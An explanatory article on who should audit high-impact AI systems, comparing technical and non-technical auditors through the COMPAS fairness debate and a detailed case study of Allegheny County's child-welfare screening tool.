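# Who should audit high-impact AI systems, and what skills non-technical reviewers need

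## What an AI audit is and why people disagree about who should do it

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated question or standard. Companies commission audits to learn whether their own software works. Regulators, researchers and campaigners audit other organisations' software to learn whether it discriminates, breaks the law or falls short of its seller's promises. Audits matter most for high-impact systems, whose errors can seriously affect people's rights, income, family, safety or access to services. Examples include software that ranks job applicants, scores benefit claims for fraud or advises judges on bail, although the exact definition of "high-impact" varies between laws. Audits are one part of AI assurance, the wider set of practices for measuring and reporting how far people can trust an AI system.

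People agree that engineers should help audit AI systems, but they disagree about whether caseworkers, lawyers, journalists, campaigners and ordinary users should too. Part of the disagreement comes from the history of auditing. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. AI auditing also descends from workplace safety inspection and from field experiments on discrimination. In one such experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with either white-sounding or black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. People who think of an audit as a way to reassure investors, as in accounting, probably want qualified professionals and fixed standards. Those who think of it as a way to expose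 problems, as in the résumé experiment, see less reason why an outsider should need anyone's permission.

Definitions of an AI audit differ. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count an assessment as an audit only if it compares a named target with stated expectations and aims at accountability. The assessors must also be independent of the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company. Mökander divides audits by subject matter. Technology-oriented audits examine a system's outputs for different inputs. Process-oriented audits examine how the system's provider governs itself and controls quality, and may involve no code.

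### The steps, and where engineering skill is indispensable

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: discovering possible harms, identifying the standard, analysing performance, and communicating the result. Auditors often fail to get access or secure a remedy, so these should count as separate steps, making six in total. A hypothetical system to audit is software that decides which discharged hospital patients a nurse will phone.

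First, somebody has to decide which patients the software might fail and what would count as failing them. A ward nurse may know that patients in temporary housing rarely answer the phone, which no one would learn from the code. Engineers can explain which questions a test could answer, but they have no special authority over which questions matter. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends bringing in technical, domain, legal and organisational experts while the scope, the test plan and the criteria for passing are still open.

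The auditors then need access to data. An employee can often just ask for it, but an outsider may have to file a public-records request, collect results from a website automatically, or persuade users to donate their own data. Lawyers and reporters are good at filing records requests, and programmers are good at automated collection. Engineers also know which files to request, and a records request that omits the right table can waste months.

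Engineering or statistical skill becomes essential at the testing step, at least when the test involves a model, its code or large amounts of data. Someone must run the software on thousands of records, count the errors for each group and work out whether any difference between groups could be due to chance. Other kinds of testing need different people. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, gives the example of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or produce harmful output. Red teaming to discover unforeseen harms requires a broad set of testers who use the system in realistic ways, while red teaming to check a particular safeguard may work best with specialists in the behaviour it should block.

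Judging the result means comparing it with a standard. If a regulation sets a numerical threshold, the comparison is arithmetic. Otherwise, someone has to decide how many missed patients are too many, and for whom, and training in computer science is not enough to answer that. Reporting requires people who can write for a hospital board, a regulator or the public, and an engineer to check that the simplified version is still true.

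The last step is the remedy, in which the owner repairs the system, withdraws it or compensates people. Auditors have little power over this step. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed people who had worked on AI audits, and 80% of them had recommended changes that the system's owner never made. Of 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 lacked any commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. Better statistics alone rarely make an owner act, but pressure from a manager, a regulator, a court or a newspaper can.

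### In-house, hired and independent reviewers

In-house auditors examine their own employer's systems. Hired outside auditors work under contract to the organisation whose system they examine. Independent outside auditors, who may be researchers, journalists, campaign groups or public bodies, have no contract with that organisation. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call these first-, second- and third-party auditors. In their survey, 58% of hired auditors and 50% of independent ones lacked access to data or to the technical parts of a system, while no in-house auditor did. Publishing was easier for independent auditors, half of whom said they always disclosed their results. These percentages are based on only 12 in-house, 16 hired and 11 independent auditors.

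Researchers do not all use this numbering the same way. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, follow an older convention from other industries, in which a second-party audit is an audit of a supplier by a customer or the customer's agent. A third party is any ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. When Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar, that was a third-party audit under this convention, but a second-party audit under Costanza-Chock and colleagues' scheme. Raji and colleagues also note that convention does not treat investigations by journalists and academics as audits, which excludes the people whom the other scheme calls third parties. Birhane and colleagues drop the numbers and call anyone with a contract "internal", including an outside firm. *Frontier AI Auditing*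 (2026), a proposal for examining the leading AI companies, keeps "third-party" in its subtitle and calls for rigorous safeguards of independence.

The definition of an audit matters because the label helps sell products. The company pymetrics, which screens job candidates, funded an audit of its own software, and several of its employees co-wrote the resulting paper with the outside researchers. Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that when pymetrics advertised this as a third-party audit, many researchers objected in an open letter.

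Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an auditor's independence instead of just declaring it. Their scale is based on who controls the auditor. The lowest level is self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then by a separate organisation that the audited party pays. At the highest level, someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. They write that most "third-party" audits of algorithms are one level below the top. Journalists and campaigners are hard to place on the scale because they take no money from the company but usually have no right of access either. It is safer to state who paid, who had access and who could publish than to rely on a number.

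### What each kind of auditor tends to achieve

Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to compare auditors by their results. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, then examined selected organisations in six fields outside academia.

| Who audits | Usual methods | What tended to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Quantitative tests, simulations, surveys, interviews | Often unclear; media coverage; occasional changes to a system |
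| Journalists | Reporting, data collection, statistics, document review | Regulatory action, lawsuits, reforms |
| Civil society groups | Interviews, forensics, records requests, campaigning | Court victories, moratoriums, abolition of a system |
| Government bodies | Document review, testing, interviews | Fines and new standards |
| Law firms | Testimony, document review, legal research | Withdrawal or reform when acting for people harmed; otherwise hard to trace |
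| Consultancies | Assessment frameworks, document review | Mostly unclear or unstated |
| Companies publishing audit reports | Consultation with experts and affected groups | Some reforms and promises of more |

Journalism came out as the most effective. Birhane and colleagues connect reporters' audits with the end of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients, and with a US Department of Justice settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, won an injunction in Idaho against an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. Academics were less ambitious, and only 14% of the abstracts of their product and model audits mentioned accountability.

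The ranking needs some caution because the evidence on journalism comes from two prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, and the evidence on consultancies comes from three firms whose work is largely confidential. Famous successes are also easy to find, whereas the public doesn't see the problems a company fixes quietly. Birhane and colleagues themselves doubt that the type of auditor decides the outcome. An audit's goal, target, design, scope and communication seemed to matter more, and audits that named a specific product and made specific demands did better than less focused ones. They also note that campaigners communicate well but sometimes lack the capacity for complex statistics, while academics can do the statistics but struggle to engage the public.

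### The argument for leaving audits to specialists

People who cannot run a model cannot detect many of its faults. An in-house audit lead at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that any good audit must have "some sort of measurable, code-based aspect". A lawyer can read a fraud score's documentation and a claimant can describe being wrongly accused, but neither can establish from that information how often the score is wrong across a hundred thousand people.

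Other people can also repeat technical tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for procedures that are automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, so that different auditors treat companies the same way. A conversation with twelve benefit claimants may reveal a lot, but a second auditor cannot rerun it to check the answer. Enforcement also depends on repeatability. A test against a defined metric can oblige a company to make repairs or keep a product off the market, as Bogen observes, whereas a company can argue for years about what an open-ended finding means.

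Lay reviewers also differ among themselves. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of workshops with teachers in Hawai'i, favours community auditing. But it found that teachers with deep roots in the islands and those recently arrived from the mainland differed in which harms they could recognise. The study recommends that participants record their reasoning and discuss disagreements, which is sensible but leaves open whose view prevails when the discussion ends. The audit lead at the social media company said that, in their experience, consultation exercises had produced plenty of sticky notes and "maybe a couple of product tweaks", but had never affected the code or the data.

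These are good arguments about testing, but they are much weaker for the other steps, because an audit that gives a reproducible answer to a badly chosen question is still a poor audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander, whose own proposal is highly technical, concede that excellent evidence produces only "well-attested irrelevance" when the audit is badly designed.

### The argument for a wider group

People who work with a system, or are affected by it, know things about its setting that testing the model will not reveal. For example, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) traces the crashes partly to a software change released without adequate review and partly to pilots' lack of training in countering the resulting errors. Examining the software alone could have caught the first problem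 but not the second. Of the 58 documents the paper reviews on audits that look beyond the model, however, nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an approach rather than applying an existing one.

The disagreement is also about values. Reid Blackman, who runs an ethics consultancy, pointed out to Costanza-Chock and colleagues that software tools offer many numerical definitions of fairness and that no system can satisfy all of them. Someone has to make an ethical choice about which definition suits the case.

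Advocates of a wider group also argue that it would be more independent. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers on its own AI team who had criticised large language models. Hired firms face similar but milder pressure. Expert auditors have discretion wherever a rule is ambiguous, and *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) warns that this gives platforms an incentive to shop for a convenient auditor. This is a sound argument for using outsiders, but not for using non-engineers in particular. Before 2019, the US standards agency NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups in its regular tests of facial recognition, so it overlooked error rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men. Two outsiders, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had already published on the problem in the 2018 Gender Shades study, and both were computer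 scientists.

The remaining consideration is legitimacy. Raji and colleagues note that a company selling policing software naturally attends to the police officers who buy it, although residents of the district bear many of the consequences. Letting those residents help decide what the audit examines gives them a say in something done to them. This argument is more moral than empirical, and it would hold even if the residents found no faults that engineers had missed.

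Few writers on either side want their preferred auditors to do all the auditing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls audits by researchers and civil society vital but treats them as one part of a system that also includes official inspection and certification. For government software, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) regards audit units inside agencies as necessary but insufficient. It proposes adding outside government auditors, such as inspectors general, and warns that oversight bodies need more technical capacity. The disagreement is over who chooses an audit's questions and decides its conclusions, since hardly anyone proposes that untrained people should run the statistics.

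### ProPublica, COMPAS and two meanings of fair

In 2016, ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, brought that disagreement to public attention by examining a program called COMPAS. The company Northpointe sold COMPAS to courts and prisons to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime, on a scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe told the reporters the basic components of its formula but did not share the calculations, which it considered proprietary.

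The reporters worked from the outputs instead. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they chose Broward County, Florida, because it used COMPAS heavily before trial and Florida has strong open-records laws. Through a records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They kept those scored before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, following Northpointe's guide, and treated any medium or high score as a flag.

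Their main finding was a racial gap in the false positive rate, which is the share of people a system flags among those it should not flag. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend (45%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23%). It had also made the opposite error, giving a low score to 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of black reoffenders.

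Northpointe replied that the program was unbiased because flagged defendants reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. ProPublica's own tables show similar rates, 63% for flagged black defendants and 59% for flagged white defendants. The company considered the unequal false positive rates a natural result of applying one rule to groups with different score distributions. ProPublica stood by its story and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who observed that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how often flagged people reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway.

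Even a better program generally could not satisfy both of them, and a small example shows why. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. The score flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 70% of its flags in each group are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
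| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 140 |
| All flags, of which 70% are right | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5% |

The score treats the groups identically by Northpointe's measure, but by ProPublica's, a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. This gap arises without prejudice or a programming mistake, because group A has more reoffenders. The same catch rate therefore produces more flags in group A, and the 30% of those flags that are wrong fall on a smaller number of innocent people. If a designer raised group B's false positive rate to 30% to match, while still catching 140 reoffenders, group B would have 240 wrong flags and only 37% of its flags would be right.

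Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the share of flags that are right, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who are not flagged. In the example, PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 for both groups, so the last two terms multiply to 0.3. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the FPR is again 30% for group A and 7.5% for group B. If p differs between groups and PPV does not, the groups cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the Broward data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

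Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions: a given score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. They can hold approximately only if one of those cases is close to true. The theorem also applies to scores that human judges assign.

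*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had assembled their two-year data incorrectly, which put the reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%, though the false positive rates barely changed. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica also misdescribed its central figure, saying that the program had misclassified 45% of *higher-risk* black defendants. In fact, 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had been classified as higher risk. ProPublica's own tables show that, among defendants classified as higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so this error rate is higher for white defendants. Reviewers need to distinguish these two denominators to follow the debate, and even a team able to run regressions confused them.

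The proofs show what a court gives up under each measure, but not which measure it should choose. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Choosing the measure is therefore not a purely technical decision.

### How often auditors involve the people affected

If such choices are partly ethical, one might expect auditors to consult the people affected. Costanza-Chock and colleagues looked for evidence that they do. Their field scan identified 438 people and 189 organisations working in or near AI auditing. They interviewed 10 leading figures and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

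Of the 46 auditors who answered the question, 19 (41%) said that involving those most at risk of harm was critical to their work. Only 2 (4%) linked to a documented method that showed such involvement. The survey could not establish why, though client confidentiality may explain part of the gap. But the same auditors' other practices also suggest that they pay more attention to technical quality than to the people affected. More than three-quarters checked the quality of training data, while only about half checked whether people had a working way to report harm or appeal a decision.

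The sample was small and mostly American, and it left out community-led audits almost by design, so it probably understates participation across the field. It does describe the professionals whom organisations hire. When these respondents ranked 13 possible regulations, accreditation of auditors was among the three least popular. Costanza-Chock and colleagues nevertheless suggest considering accreditation because some auditors do careless work, but they warn that it must not shut out journalists and community groups.

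The public learns very little from a bare statement that someone has audited a system. To decide how much weight to give an audit, people need to know who did it, what skills they had, and what protected them. ProPublica's reporters could rely on a records law, and European law now gives some outside researchers access to platform data. An employee has only the protection the employer chooses to give, and a consultant's contract may forbid publication. Auditors' skills vary just as much, from regression analysis to the competences that practising auditors list for themselves and the knowledge of a nurse on a ward.

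## Caseworkers, campaigners and reporters examine a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, software to help its staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Its reviewers have included the call screeners who use it, university researchers, civil-liberties campaigners, reporters and the county itself. They disagree about whether it makes the treatment of families fairer, partly because they had access to different things and made different comparisons.

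### From a phone call to a score

A case starts when someone such as a teacher or a relative phones the county's hotline. If the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, state law requires an investigation regardless of the tool's score. For other reports, staff choose whether to investigate. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed call screeners and supervisors to learn how they make these decisions. The screener takes the call, looks up the family in public records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides, and may disagree with the screener, the score or both.

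The score comes from government records about the people named in the report. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which used child-welfare, criminal, behavioural-health and public-assistance records. That version had two statistical models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff only the highest score any child in the report received from either model. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could override by documenting the reasons.

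The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of a later version of the tool, uses an imaginary family to illustrate the single number. The three children are aged 5, 10 and 15 and have scores of 5, 10 and 18, respectively. The county has labelled the five-year-old as the alleged victim, but under its rules the whole family counts as high risk because of the eldest child's score.

The scores are also easy to misread. A score of 20 means that a child's estimated chance of removal is in the top 5% of past cases, but fewer than half of the children with that score are removed. Removal is a decision by the county, which may or may not follow from abuse. Yet Allegheny County DHS's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm". A reviewer who can't program can notice the difference by reading the technical documentation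 alongside this public description.

### What screeners did with wrong scores

For roughly its first year and a half, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score because some database queries returned zeros for families that did have a record. The county was open about the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used it to test whether staff would follow a mistaken score, an experiment that would have been unethical to set up with real families.

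De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the staff's decisions on 11,802 reports. Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases displayed as 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those who should have scored higher and to 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had good reasons for their decisions.

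This evidence is encouraging but limited. Staff caught scores that were too low much more reliably than scores that were too high, and more than half of the families mistakenly marked "mandatory" were still investigated. The "right" score in this study is the model's own output with the correct data, so the results are better evidence of resistance to a data fault than of whether staff can spot the model's ordinary mistakes. Screeners made better decisions than the faulty scores implied, but they do not seem to have discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have noticed it if the screen had shown the inputs, though they might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the originals.

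It probably helped that screeners could still hear the caller and open the underlying records, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. The second advantage may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. Closer agreement isn't necessarily worse judgement, but an agency with high staff turnover could lose people who know how to disagree with the scores.

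*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) summarises Kawakami and colleagues' finding that the county had told screeners little about how the tool worked. They also reported that screeners found it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and turned learning about it into a collaborative "game". The screen did not list the values behind a score, so screeners may often have been guessing when they explained a high one. A screener in this position can say that a score looks wrong for a particular family, but usually not why.

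Staff may also override scores for the less flattering reason that they discount those they disagree with. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where a similar tool was on trial and some teams could see its scores. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they explained it away by saying that the tool relied too much on old records and did not account for context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. The caseworkers' objections are reasonable, and other researchers share them, but people who discount most scores they disagree with will also discount some correct ones.

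### Comparing the staff with the tool alone

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff could resist bad scores, while Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened to black and white families if staff had always obeyed the scores. Using the county's records from 2016 to 2018, Cheng's team applied a hypothetical rule under which the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. The county never used such a rule, but critics had worried that it might one day save money by automating the decision.

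Under the rule, the county would have investigated 71% of black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The staff's actual decisions produced a gap of 9 points. Shortly before the paper's presentation, county employees told the researchers that they had used unsuitable files, in which the identity numbers for individual children contained errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated everything with data that the county supplied. These are the corrected rates of investigation:

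| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone, hypothetical, 2016–18 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main result held in the second analysis, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. The tool alone was more accurate than the staff in the first analysis (51.0% to 46.5%) and less accurate in the second (48.4% to 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the county later removed the child or someone soon reported the child again, and a decision not to investigate did if neither happened. This is a doubtful way to grade the staff, because they were often trying to achieve something else.

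Cheng and colleagues chose 15 as the cut-off partly because it would have produced about as many investigations as the staff carried out. In the corrected data, however, the rule would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, compared with the staff's 47%. Some of the larger gap between black and white children could simply come from investigating more people. But investigating only the "mandatory" cases would have covered 32.5% of black children and 20.8% of white children, still a gap of 11.7 points, with far fewer investigations than the staff carried out. The finding therefore doesn't seem to depend on the cut-off.

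To find out how staff narrowed the gap, the researchers visited the office in July 2021 and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. The staff said they weighed the whole situation, including what the caller had said, and adjusted for the tool because they thought it gave too much weight to a family's past. A blog post of the same title by GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota, quotes one worker who set aside a ten-year-old prison sentence because it had "nothing to do with what's going on today". Because these were interviews about decisions the office had made at least three years earlier, they offer a plausible explanation of the numbers but can't confirm it. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings in which judges' departures from a risk score made racial differences larger.

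### What the campaigners found inside the model

Screeners saw the tool's output one family at a time, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) obtained the model itself. Truth commissions and international tribunals have used statistical work by HRDAG, a non-profit. At the two groups' request, the county supplied anonymised records of reports from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of live data from early 2021. The groups mostly analysed the version in use in July 2021.

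Their best-known finding concerns disability. This version gave weight to three items from behavioural-health records, such as whether the alleged perpetrator had any history with the county's services. The auditors compared people whose records differed only in that item and found that those with a history scored 0 to 3 points higher. Three points could raise a family's score from 15 to 18, the level at which an investigation becomes mandatory unless a supervisor objects. But the auditors report "several examples" of such matches rather than an average, so their result does not show how many families reached 18 because of this item.

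They also examined the practice of giving each household one score. Scored individually, black and non-black children were spread fairly evenly over most of the scale. Under the county's household rule, 33% of black households counted as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households scored higher on average than other households of the same size, so family size did not explain the difference.

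Other variables recorded whether anyone in the household had *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A family cannot change these variables. The jail variable applied to 65% of reports about black households and 40% of reports about other households. The auditors retrained the model without the "ever" variables and compared its AUC, a standard measure of predictive performance. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Without these variables, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing the behavioural-health and juvenile-probation records as well lowered it by less than 0.01 in total.

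That is a strong result because it undermines the usual defence that a harsh variable is needed for an accurate model. But the AUC averages over all cases, so a small change in it could hide a larger change among the highest scores, where the consequences are greatest.

The matched comparison, the household scores and the retraining required a statistician, but they would have been worth little without someone who knew why they mattered. It takes legal knowledge to recognise that the diagnoses in a behavioural-health file may count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Rights & the Family Regulation System* (2026) explains that courts agree that the Act applies to child welfare but disagree about what it covers there, so legal knowledge does not settle the matter. An advocate for poor families would know that the records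 cover only people who use public services, so they leave out a parent who pays for a private therapist. It took only careful reading to find the footnote in which the developers called their threshold for choosing variables "rather arbitrary".

The auditors argue that the child-welfare system punishes poverty, and they use its critics' name for it, the "family regulation system". Their lack of neutrality matters when weighing their conclusions, but the figures come from the county's own data. They sent the county their paper in January 2023, asked again for comment in February, and had received none when they published. By then the county had moved to a newer version of the tool, which the ACLU says still used behavioural-health diagnoses.

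### Reporters, complaints and a lawsuit

Garance Burke and Sally Ho, reporters at the Associated Press (AP), brought the tool to a national audience. In their first investigation, they drew attention to inputs that could act as proxies for race, publicised Cheng and colleagues' results, and included a defence of the tool by Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services. According to a summary by the NCJA, a criminal-justice association, Dalton argued that nobody should have to make around 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information".

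In January 2023, the Associated Press (2023) reported that civil-rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. The department would not comment, and the county said it had not heard from the department. In March the reporters published the story of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, parents with developmental disabilities whose baby daughter the county had placed in foster care. The couple wondered whether the tool had singled them out, and the Associated Press reported that federal lawyers planned to interview them.

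The campaigners supplied the statistics on disability in that story. HRDAG says the article is about an investigation that it and the ACLU had pursued for more than a year. The reporters found out what data the tools used, persuaded sources to talk, and gained the trust of a family willing to be named.

The Associated Press credits its reporting with launching the federal investigation. The reporting probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause. The ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* also mentions the ACLU's reports and the research by Cheng and colleagues. It says that the department's lawyers approached a lawyer who had represented disabled family members, and that this lawyer then filed a civil-rights complaint for the Hackneys and filed or assisted with similar ones for two other families. An investigation is not a finding of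 discrimination, though people excited about this one have sometimes overlooked that.

The Hackneys sued in 2024, at first in a county court, as TribLive reported. Now in federal court, they accuse the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors of conspiring to end their parental rights because of their disabilities. On March 31, 2026, a judge rejected the defendants' argument that they could not be sued, and WPXI (2026), a Pittsburgh television station, reported that the case would go ahead. The ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true. The claims that WPXI describes are about what the county and its staff did, not about the tool's score, so the outcome of the case would reveal little about whether the tool is biased.

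### The county's evidence

The county published three reviews that it had commissioned itself: an ethical analysis by two academics, a consultancy's study of how staff adopted the tool, and a Stanford researcher's evaluation of its effects. According to Cheng and colleagues, the Stanford evaluation found that the tool improved accuracy for children whom staff chose to investigate and may have slightly reduced it for the others. It also found that the racial gap narrowed in investigations but may have widened in accuracy.

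The county's more recent summary of the research, Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, states much more confidently that the tool is reducing racial disparities. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between black and white investigation rates fell from 10.6% to 1.8% after the tool was introduced. Among investigated families, the gap in removals fell from 4.3% to 1.2%. Both figures are compared with a period in which the county had no structured way to assess risk. The first also covers only the highest-risk reports. Across all the cases in Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the gap fell only slightly, from 7.8 to 7.1 points, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change.

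The county also presents consultation as one of the project's strengths. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of the county's official documents, examines who took part. There were six community meetings about the tool, but the county's process evaluation lists the outside stakeholders as staff, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. It does not list parents who had been investigated. At the meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect new data, and the presenters correctly answered that it used only data the county already had. The ACLU, however, objected to how the county used those data.

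### A randomised trial in Colorado

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something other than the tool caused the change. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem by assigning families at random. Their trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for roughly half of the families, while the software hid it for the rest.

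Access to the score changed who was investigated but not the overall number of investigations. Black children with below-median scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores when teams could not see the score, but the rates were comparable when they could. Children also appear to have been safer, based on hospital records that neither the tool nor the social workers had used. Admissions for injuries were 21% lower among families whose scores the teams could see, and a combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower.

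The effect on the combined index is just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the effect on injuries just misses significance (p = 0.068). The racial result is based on very few people, and Grimon and Mills themselves advise caution about it. Only 170 children in the trial were black, and some of the groups in the comparison had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills also found that the score roughly halved differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but these estimates could be due to chance. Earlier drafts called the joint result highly significant because of an error in how the statistical software combined the groups, which they later corrected. The tool's developers ran the trial's randomisation and lead the research programme it belongs to, though Grimon and Mills had registered their plan in advance.

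### Why the studies can differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the score with a tool acting alone. The county compared staff who had the score with staff in earlier years. Grimon and Mills compared families whose scores workers could see with families whose scores the software hid from the same pool of workers. A score can be more unequal than the staff's decisions and still make those decisions more equal, for example by reassuring a worker who would otherwise have investigated a low-risk black family. Grimon and Mills also estimate that people with the score did better than the score would have done alone, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues.

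The analyses also covered different children. The county's most impressive figure is for children with the highest scores, Grimon and Mills's is for those with the lowest, and Cheng and colleagues counted everyone. A tool could easily help at one end of the scale and make no difference in the middle.

The tools and workplaces differed as well. The Colorado model relied mostly on past child-welfare records and left out disability, whereas the Allegheny version that the ACLU audited used jail, probation and behavioural-health data. In Colorado, managers trained staff with examples of when not to follow the score, staff knew what went into it, and no score made an investigation mandatory. Allegheny's screeners were given little explanation of the score, and an investigation became mandatory at a set threshold. The Colorado county was also 92% white. The trial is good evidence that a score can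 help well-briefed teams, but it doesn't show that Allegheny's version did.

A gap in investigation rates is only one measure of fairness, and others, such as the false positive rate, can lead to the opposite conclusion. Equal investigation rates would not have resolved the ACLU's complaint that a parent's psychiatric history should not count.

### What protected each reviewer

The screeners were probably the least secure. The county's rules let them disagree with a score but required supervisors to justify overriding the highest ones, and the county could tighten those rules. Cheng and colleagues kept their interviewees anonymous so that nobody could identify them at work, a sensible precaution when employees criticise a system their managers support.

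University researchers depended on the county for data and access to the office, though Cheng and colleagues say they did their analysis and writing independently. Both sides benefited, since county employees noticed the faulty identity numbers. But the arrangement also relied on goodwill, and Kawakami and colleagues remark that public agencies rarely give researchers this kind of access.

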